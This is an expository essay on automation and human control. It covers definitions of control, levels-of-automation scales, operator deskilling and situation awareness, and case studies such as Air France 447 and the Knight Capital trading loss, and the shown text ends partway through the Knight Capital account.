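# Automation, the Loss of Human Control, and the Question of Who Steers Complex Systems

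## What it means to control an automated system

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people would otherwise do. It ranges from a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off to software that routes trains or flies an airliner. It is seldom complete, and in most automated workplaces people still set the machine up, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what happens to human control in such arrangements. Two claims recur in their arguments, often together.

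The claim about tasks is that each time a machine takes over another part of a job, a person loses some control to it. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already contains this worry, in the complaint that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs in which people had great responsibility and very little to do. The claim about whole systems is that nobody directs them, or that they direct themselves, an idea the political theorist Langdon Winner examined at book length in the 1970s. Such a system, for example a railway or a stock market, is sociotechnical, meaning that people, organisations, rules and machines produce its results only together.

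Neither claim implies the other. A bakery owner may automate every oven and still decide what the bakery sells, and a housing market with no machinery can produce prices that nobody chose. Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what "control" means.

### Setting goals and getting them

To control engineers, control means adjusting an input to a machine so that some output behaves as desired. That definition works for a boiler, but a school teacher or a governing party can also be in control, or lose it, with no such input to adjust. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes defining control more broadly as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are "not a foregone conclusion".

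Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery gets what she wanted but has not controlled the outcome, because she got it by luck, not reliably. The definition also concerns whether people get what they want, whereas everyday talk of control means mastery over some object. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has mastered his fields and has a great harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

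People can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a court receives more machine-made fake evidence than it can sift, it can no longer reliably do its job, even though no machine is deciding cases. Control is therefore not a fixed quantity divided between humans and machines, and the fact that machines now do more is not enough to show that automation takes control from people.

Chin and colleagues' definition has a weakness, because it allows goals that nobody ever stated and that an observer infers from behaviour. On their account, mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, though no one set it. Allowing such goals is useful because it lets them speak of control by a company or a scattered research community. But an observer can read a goal into almost anything a system reliably does, so almost every system counts as controlled by somebody, if only by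 itself. This is a serious problem for the claim that no one steers a system, though it hardly arises for a signaller at a railway junction, because everyone knows what the timetable is.

Other theorists would drop the vocabulary of control altogether. Chin and colleagues discuss two, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can perturb a social system but never command it, and who recommend "attunement" to its workings instead. Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system works and then shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control. That seems right, so the dispute is partly about words.

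### The four conditions

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone needs to be in control. The easiest to forget is the ability to set and revise goals. Circumstances change and some goals turn out to be unattainable, so a job seeker may have to apply elsewhere, or give up the search and retire early. An organisation that can no longer revise its goals has lost some control, even if it still meets every target.

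A second requirement is a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off if needed, and reads the temperature again, which now includes the effect of its last action. Each step can fail separately. A sensor may report too late or too coarsely, a decision rule may be too rigid for the case, and a correct action may come at the wrong moment. Deciding also requires a model of how the environment will respond, either in someone's head or in a program.

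Control also requires capacity, a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated exactly in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different possibilities. Suppose a heater has to protect a room against 12 grades of weather, which would cool the room by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 degrees. The heater has 4 settings, which warm the room by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. The outcome is the cooling that remains. If the heater stays at one setting, the 12 grades of weather produce 12 different outcomes. By changing the setting to suit the weather, an operator can reduce these to 3 outcomes (0, 4 or 8 degrees of remaining cooling), but no fewer, because each outcome can cover at most 4 grades of weather.

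At a fixed setting, no two grades of weather give the same outcome, so each setting can produce a given outcome for at most one grade. Four settings can therefore bring at most 4 of the 12 grades to any one outcome, and covering all the weather takes at least 12/4 = 3 outcomes. The operator can reach this minimum by bringing grades 0 to 3 to no cooling, grades 4 to 7 to 4 degrees of cooling, and grades 8 to 11 to 8 degrees. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, then *R* responses to *D* disturbances leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. To hold the room at one temperature through all the weather, the operator would need 12 settings.

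The limit applies even to an operator who never makes a mistake, so training and vigilance cannot remove it. But it depends on the assumption about outcomes. If the room had thick walls, several grades of weather would have the same effect indoors, and four settings might be enough. An operator can therefore regain control of an unruly process in two ways, by adding responses or by reducing the disturbances.

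Chin and colleagues add that only the responses a system will actually use count. A powerful boiler counts as a weak one if its installer has locked it at half power. Timing also matters, and a heating system that measured the temperature once a year would fail however powerful it was. Automation can therefore increase human control by supplying responses that people lack or are too slow to make. It can also reduce that control, such as when a designer removes a manual switch or leaves it in place but teaches nobody to use it.

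Finally, when people pursue a goal through others or through machines, the subordinate goals have to fit the main one. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, but their unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, don't matter. This condition is in tension with the one about capacity. A company that fixes every turn of the route gets exactly the behaviour it wants until a road closes, and then the driver has no permitted response.

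### How much the machine does

Researchers have tried to grade the machine's share of a task. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
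| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Accepting it or finding another |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal after approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for objections, then acts | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
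| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it so decides | Receiving what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The steps between levels differ in size. If a distracted operator fails to respond, the machine stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no part in individual decisions, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out. The scale thus uses a single number for the loss of choice, consent and information, which are different things. Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about the scale's success. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his remark in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

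Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, in contrast to the older practice of assigning each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the task itself into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

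Railway signalling is a good test case. A signaller decides which way each train goes and in what order trains pass through a junction, and normally only one train may occupy a section of track at a time. British signallers once set routes by pulling levers connected to the trackside equipment. Panels with buttons arrived in the 1950s and screens in the 1980s. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three widely used ways of working on a screen. With manual working, the signaller sets each route. With auto-routes, the signaller sets a fixed path and the computer sends every arriving train along it. With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software uses the timetable to work out the routes.

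| | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Computer shows where and which each train is | Same | Same |
| Analysing | Signaller checks route, timing and conflicts | Computer detects the train; signaller checks the rest | Computer |
| Deciding | Signaller picks the route and the moment | Signaller picks the route; computer picks the moment | Computer picks both |
| Acting | Signaller selects each route; equipment moves the points | Computer sets the route | Computer sets the route |
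| Power to block | Interlocking | Interlocking; signaller can cancel the auto-route | Interlocking; signaller can close off track or signals |

The interlocking in the bottom row is a safety mechanism that stops anyone from setting two conflicting routes. Mechanical versions date from the 1800s. So even in the column headed "Manual", a machine can block a human's action. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder leaves out this case because it covers only whether the human can stop the machine. It would be odd to say that the interlocking took control from signallers, since they want to prevent collisions and it helps them do so more reliably.

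Balfe and colleagues tested six experienced signallers from a London signal box on a training simulator for half an hour with each way of working, and closed a busy platform halfway through. The simulator scored them against the timetable, and they averaged 75 per cent with manual working, 82 with auto-routes and 85 with ARS. Scores varied least between signallers under ARS. But two of the six did better with auto-routes than with ARS, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Signallers rated their workload lowest under ARS throughout, but it also rose the most when the platform closed, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with a rise from 4.4 to 5.5 with manual working.

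The signallers' use of "reminders", electronic safety markers that stop anyone from using a piece of track or a signal, is more telling. All three conditions called for reminders around the closed platform, yet signallers spent about 14 seconds placing them under ARS and only 2 to 3 seconds under the other two. ARS acts without needing approval, which would put it around level 7, but the signallers were steering it in advance by using reminders to limit it to the decisions they wanted. Six people and one kind of disruption are a small basis for general conclusions. The signallers' behaviour does fit Jamieson and Skraaning's warning that models of levels and stages may not describe what operators do in real complex systems.

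### Delegation and loss

Even so, the signallers had given up some of their decisions. Chin and colleagues sort goals and decisions into levels. Operational decisions are the lowest and most procedural, such as which signal to clear for the train now arriving. Tactical decisions organise them, for example into a plan for running the service around a closed platform. Strategic decisions are long-term and often vague, such as which places the railway should serve and how often. ARS takes over most operational decisions. Signallers still make tactical ones, using reminders, while strategic ones belong to people who may have no experience of signalling.

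Gaining control at a higher level can require giving it up at a lower one. Chin and colleagues call this the "control paradox", a term they take from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing any single sheep, and a manager who dictates every step to a research team is unlikely to get the best solution from it. Delegation in this sense means handing over a task while keeping the power to check it and take it back, and a person who no longer has that power has lost control.

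People can lose the power to control a system while the formal arrangement stays the same. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes this point using "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Beyond the right to operate the machine, this requires that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, that they can intervene effectively, and that someone can trace responsibility for the result. A doctor who may reject a computer's diagnosis has no meaningful control if the program then overrules the correction, and neither does a supervisor whose system acts faster than a person can react. Loss of control can also affect higher-level plans, because if nobody can change an operational goal after it has become pointless, the plans that depend on it fail as well.

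One person can also have control over a system while another does not, so the claim that automation takes control from people is often ambiguous. When a delivery company installs software that sets routes, its drivers decide less than before and its managers may decide more. If so, the drivers have lost control to the managers through the software.

### Can automation and human control both be high?

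Shneiderman attacks the claim more directly. He thinks that the ten levels, and the similar levels that the car industry adopted for self-driving, wrongly place human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, so that more of one means less of the other. He admits that one of his own textbooks did the same. He proposes two separate scales instead. A piano has high human control and low automation, an airbag has the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. He is most interested in the combination of high control and high automation, where he places well-designed modern devices. A camera automates a great deal, but its owner still takes the picture she wants, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer incisions than she could by hand.

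Two scales also allow for two kinds of failure, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates as separate risks. Over-automation leaves people unable to correct the machine. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of one automatic system that the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Over-control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes that a simple device would have prevented, such as starting a car when drunk.

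This objection succeeds against the universal claim that every increase in automation reduces human control. It needs only one good counterexample, and the interlocking is one even if the camera is not. But defenders of the claim have several replies.

Shneiderman concedes that airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators leave no time for human control, and he places them in the corner of his framework where human control is low and automation is high. He adds that computers can take over more tasks as conditions become standardised, as they are in a lift shaft. If the fast tasks and the routine tasks both end up in that corner, the corner where human control and automation are both high is left with work that is complex, poorly understood and slow enough for people to take part in. This class of work is important, but it may be shrinking.

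A second reply is that the two sides are measuring control at different levels. The surgeon controls the incision and the photographer controls the picture, but neither controls each motor or each exposure calculation. At the operational level, the trade-off is close to a matter of definition, because no person controls an action that a machine takes without human input. Shneiderman's own forecast for road traffic shows that it can also be unclear whose control is being measured. He expects drivers to need less control as regional centres supervise the flow of thousands of cars. Total human control may well go up, but each driver would have less.

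The last reply is that Shneiderman argues from examples of good design, and what designers could achieve is a poor guide to what employers will buy or what operators will be able to do after ten years of watching a screen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" are part of this objection. The signallers illustrate the gap quite well. They met the timetable best under ARS, which supports Shneiderman, but Balfe and colleagues could score only the whole half hour, not the disrupted part alone, so their figures don't measure how well people steered when the software was least reliable.

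More automation takes operational decisions away from the people who used to make them, but whether it also takes away their control over anything they care about depends on the case. To find out, it helps to ask whether people can still change the goal, notice when the system departs from it, and intervene in time to make a difference. If the answer to any of these is no, a condition for control is missing, even if those people are formally in charge.

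Whether people control an automated system depends on which people one considers. A driver can do nothing about an airbag during the few hundredths of a second in which it inflates, but the manufacturer's engineers have time to study thousands of crashes, change the trigger and recall the cars. The claim that no one steers a system is therefore true only if none of those who might steer it, such as the operating company, the ministry or the regulator, can do so, either alone or together.

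## How operators lose the ability to take over

Keeping a person on hand in case a machine fails makes sense only if someone who has spent months watching a process can take over at short notice and run it well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this much harder. She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck.

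Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Something unusual is probably happening by then, so the operator needs more skill than average. But the machine has taken over the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

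Researchers say an operator is "out of the loop" when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take it over. Bainbridge describes three losses that happen at different speeds. Skill fades over a long period without use, while attention fades within about half an hour. Knowledge of the current state of the process starts to go out of date as soon as the operator stops controlling it.

### Skill, attention and knowledge of the current state

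Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, and it settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct too much and overshoot the other way. Bainbridge took this contrast from earlier studies of process operators and added that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has only been monitoring the process may therefore behave like a beginner when taking over. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because a swinging needle could be caused by a fault in the plant or by the operator's own clumsy correction.

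Mental skills also depend on practice. People are slow to recall knowledge that they rarely use, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to acquire.

Her evidence for skill decay is indirect. The studies compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow the same people through years of monitoring. It is reasonable to infer from what psychologists know about practice that a skilled person drifts back towards the beginner's level, but those studies did not measure it.

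Bainbridge had firmer evidence on attention. Vigilance experiments since Mackworth's in 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some managers make operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

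A machine that has worked well for a long time makes this worse, because operators stop checking it properly. This is usually called complacency, though the word suggests a moral failing where there may be none. Checking a system that has been right thousands of times takes effort and almost never finds an error. Employers can't detect complacency by asking operators how much they trust the machine, because trust and actual reliance are often only weakly correlated, according to a presentation published by the US National Academies. Overworked operators will rely on a system they distrust, and operators who enjoy a task may do it themselves even when they trust the machine.

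Operators' ability to take over can also be studied outside industry, in partly automated cars, which steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

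The remaining loss affects even an operator who is alert and fully practised. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides taking in the readings, they predicted what would happen, such as which tank would soon need attention, and decided what they would do about it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no time for this and must act on very little information. Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, if a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings look normal until the controller reaches its limit.

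Psychologists now study this as situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and predict what will happen next. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found that people with better awareness tended to perform better, though the association was moderate. Part of the association may arise because people who are coping well have more time to look around.

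### Does more automation make takeover worse?

If Bainbridge was right, operators of highly automated systems should do worse after a failure than operators of less automated ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is named after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. A higher degree of automation should improve results and reduce operators' workload while the system works, but make their performance worse when it fails.

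The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by three of the same researchers and a colleague. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. They then ranked the systems' results, counting two as tied if the difference was not statistically significant.

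They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of systems. Tau is +1 if the more automated system scores higher in every pair, −1 if it scores lower in every pair, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and the most automated one scores higher than the other two, which tie. The more automated system then scores higher in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

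The result would be 0.82 whether the best system was slightly or vastly better. Tau therefore measures how consistently automation helps or harms, but not by how much. The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
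| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

Automation's benefit in routine work is clearer than its harm after a failure. Three of the nine takeover experiments showed no sign of harm, and the workload result fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers also separately analysed six experiments that compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also choose the action. Here the pattern was much stronger, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of the situation. This is plausible, and it would give designers a useful point at which to stop automating. But the −0.90 figure rests on little data. At least two of the six experiments had no measure of takeover performance, according to a table reproduced in *Apostasy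 in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018).

A larger problem is that the participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in realistic settings was an obvious drawback.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to fill this gap with data from a full-scope nuclear simulator, a control room connected to a model of the whole plant. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures using four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing automation. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The crews had to recognise the problem and close another valve to isolate the stuck one, while further disturbances occurred and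 the reactor eventually shut down automatically.

The predicted trade-off did not appear. More automation had no detectable effect on crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Their situation awareness went up with automation, although the lumberjack model predicts that it should go down.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the valve stuck but the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. A system that helps people deal with faults might well make them better at it, as long as the system keeps working. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.

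Wickens and colleagues also criticised how Jamieson and Skraaning's study measured awareness. After each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire about how important various plant readings had been. But an operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference. Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. As automation increased, the crews reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop.

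In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion. To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or task performance. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation events to argue that it is too narrow to count only a breakdown of the automation itself as automation failure. In real accidents, an automatic system may do exactly what its designers intended, but with false data from a broken sensor.

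Other simulator results also supported them. In one experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers working alone, so the experiment was a poor test of normal crews. In another study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but reported that these did not show the expected decline in performance.

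The nuclear results are good evidence against a general rule that more automation makes expert crews worse at handling plant faults, but weak evidence about what happens when the automation itself becomes unavailable, which is the situation Bainbridge's argument is about. It is still unclear whether the students' results apply to experts in that situation, or which failures an experiment should include.

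None of these experiments settles the question of skill decay, because a person's skill hardly changes during an experiment. Crews who tried four versions of a procedure system brought the same years of experience to each one. The dispute is therefore mostly about attention and knowledge of the current state. Studying skill decay requires observing people after they have worked with automation for months or years.

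### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the recorders and published its final report in July 2012. The times below are in Universal Time on 1 June.

At about 02:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots stayed at the controls, with the autopilot flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. At about 02:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather they had seen on the radar.

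At 02:10:05 the airspeed readings became wrong, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

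The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft was rolling right, and he corrected with large side-to-side movements while pulling the nose up. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was soon climbing at nearly 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed they had lost the speed readings and then told him to go back down. He eased the climb but did not stop it.

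At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned at about 02:11:42, roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Around this time the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them, and the warning did not work without valid data. The aircraft was passing about 35,000 feet with its nose up, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

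Soon after 02:12 both co-pilots said that they had no valid indications. When the pilot flying briefly pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the measured speeds rose enough for the computers to accept them, and the stall warning started again. At 02:13:32 he announced that they were approaching 10,000 feet. Both co-pilots then moved their controls at the same time, before the pilot flying handed over to his colleague. The recording ended at 02:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

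The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, and the original fault lasted at most about a minute. The BEA found that the crew never identified the stall, and that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

This makes the accident a poor example of skill decay in the strict sense, because nobody had taught the co-pilots the skills they lacked. It is closer to Bainbridge's concern that later generations of operators may never learn manual control. The accident clearly shows the loss of current knowledge, since two people who had been supervising a steady cruise suddenly had to work out the state of the aircraft with unreliable instruments. There is much less sign of complacency, since the pilots were awake and discussing the weather, and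 the autopilot's disconnection was obvious to them.

Other things made recovery harder, including the behaviour of the stall warning and the fact that the two pilots' control sticks do not move together, so neither could easily feel what the other was doing. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to icing and kept control. The accident proves that a trained crew can fail to take over a flyable aircraft, but it does not show how often this happens.

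### A decline among experienced doctors

A study from Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), comes closer to measuring the slow loss directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed without the software after they had become used to it.

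Four centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

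If the software caused the drop, it did so remarkably fast for such experienced doctors. They seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A doctor who expects the software to mark suspicious spots may search the screen less carefully, and may keep doing so when the software is off. In Bainbridge's terms, that would be a loss of attention more than of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

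But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. In the later period, even doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. Their searching may have got so much worse that the software could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the apparent loss of skill is not real. Three months at four centres in one country cannot separate these explanations or show whether the effect lasts.

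### Safer flights with less practised crews

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, and anyone who concludes from all this that automation makes it more dangerous has to explain that improvement. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a drop of about 39-fold. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, also counts accidents in which nobody dies. It reported an average of one accident per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one per 810,000 in 2020–2024.

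Airbus compiles accident rates for four generations of jets: the early ones, those with better autopilots, those with electronic displays and navigation computers, and those whose computers keep them within safe limits of speed and attitude. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The A330 that crashed in 2009 belongs to the newest and safest generation.

Airbus sells such aircraft and has an interest in this comparison, but the general trend is not in doubt. It is harder to say how much of the trend is due to automation. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training all improved over the same decades, and older aircraft often fly for poorer airlines from worse airports.

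Even so, the statistics are compatible with Bainbridge's argument. The risk from failed automation depends on how often crews have to take over and how often they then fail. If automation fails once in 10,000 flights and crews lose the aircraft in one takeover out of 100, one aircraft is lost per million flights. Suppose better equipment then reduces failures to one in a million flights, but the crews, now badly out of practice, lose the aircraft in one takeover out of 10. One aircraft is then lost per 10 million flights. This risk falls tenfold even though crews have become ten times worse at taking over.

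These numbers are invented, but the relationship holds generally. This part of the risk falls whenever the failure rate drops by a larger factor than the crews' chance of mishandling a failure rises. A falling accident rate is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole is safer, but it doesn't show whether crews have kept their skills, so airlines have to test them to find out.

For the average flight, the loss of skill hardly matters because automation makes passengers safer overall, and a return to less automated aircraft would probably cause more deaths. But there could be even fewer accidents if crews kept their skills. The net safety benefit also depends on automation that very rarely fails. An industry that copies the airlines' level of automation without their reliability may get both unpractised operators and frequent failures.

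### What practice can and cannot restore

The obvious remedy is to let operators practise. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. After the crash of Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular training in manual handling, including recovery from a stall at high altitude.

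Some operators may readily take manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since operators who know they can take over have a better job than those who only watch.

Operators who practice on the real process may do the job worse than the automation would, however. A pilot who flies by hand with passengers on board flies less precisely than the autopilot. A doctor who leaves the software off to stay in training may miss an adenoma, which puts the patient at risk. Simulators avoid this problem, but they cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She thought it odd to drill operators in following written procedures and then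 rely on their intelligence when the procedures did not cover the situation.

Practice can maintain operators' skill, but it does not restore the other two things they lose. A well-trained person still loses concentration after half an hour in front of a display where little happens, and still needs time to grasp what the process is doing. Deliberately making the computer fail more often would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge rejected this because operators would stop trusting the system.

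Designers can instead leave more of the work to people. The National Academies presentation recommends automation that helps with diagnosis and leaves the decision to the operator. This reduces the harm from a failure, but gives up some of the benefit of automation when nothing fails. The 2014 meta-analysis likewise found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without some risk to the operator's ability to take over.

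How much any of this helps depends on the time available. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator can work out what has happened and shut it down by hand. With somewhat less time, well-rehearsed responses may keep the situation stable while the operator thinks. Bainbridge saw no useful role for manual takeover in failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. The response then has to be automatic and reliable. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

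## When systems act faster or more often than people can check

Even an operator who has kept every skill may be unable to intervene. The machine may do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it, or it may produce more output than anyone can check.

People can prevent a harm only if they can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice that a tank is leaking, five to work out which valve to close and one to close it. The operator needs eight minutes in total, which is soon enough if the tank would run dry in ten minutes but too late if it would run dry in six. Training can shorten the operator's response, and a bigger tank can lengthen the time available.

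The volume condition is that items must not arrive faster than the reviewers can check them. Suppose 20 reviewers receive 300 items an hour. To get through them all, they can spend only 4 minutes on each item. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, each reviewer can do 6 an hour and the team can do 120, so 180 items an hour go without one. The team would need 50 reviewers to keep up.

If the 180 items wait, the team needs an hour and a half to clear them. New items join the back of the queue, and a fault in one of them goes unnoticed for all that time, so a shortage of reviewers can break the speed condition too. An hourly average can hide the problem. The team can check 120 items spread evenly over an hour, but if all 120 arrive at once, the last ones wait 50 minutes for review.

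Reviewers can also appear to keep up with the volume by spending four minutes on a check that needs ten. A manager who sees 300 approvals an hour can't tell from that number whether anyone read the items.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the American stock market. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unwanted trading. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other trading centres.

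In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was filled. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

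The router ran on eight servers, and Knight installed the new code on them in stages starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The scheme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and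 owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account combined several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, because Power Peg then started on those servers as well.

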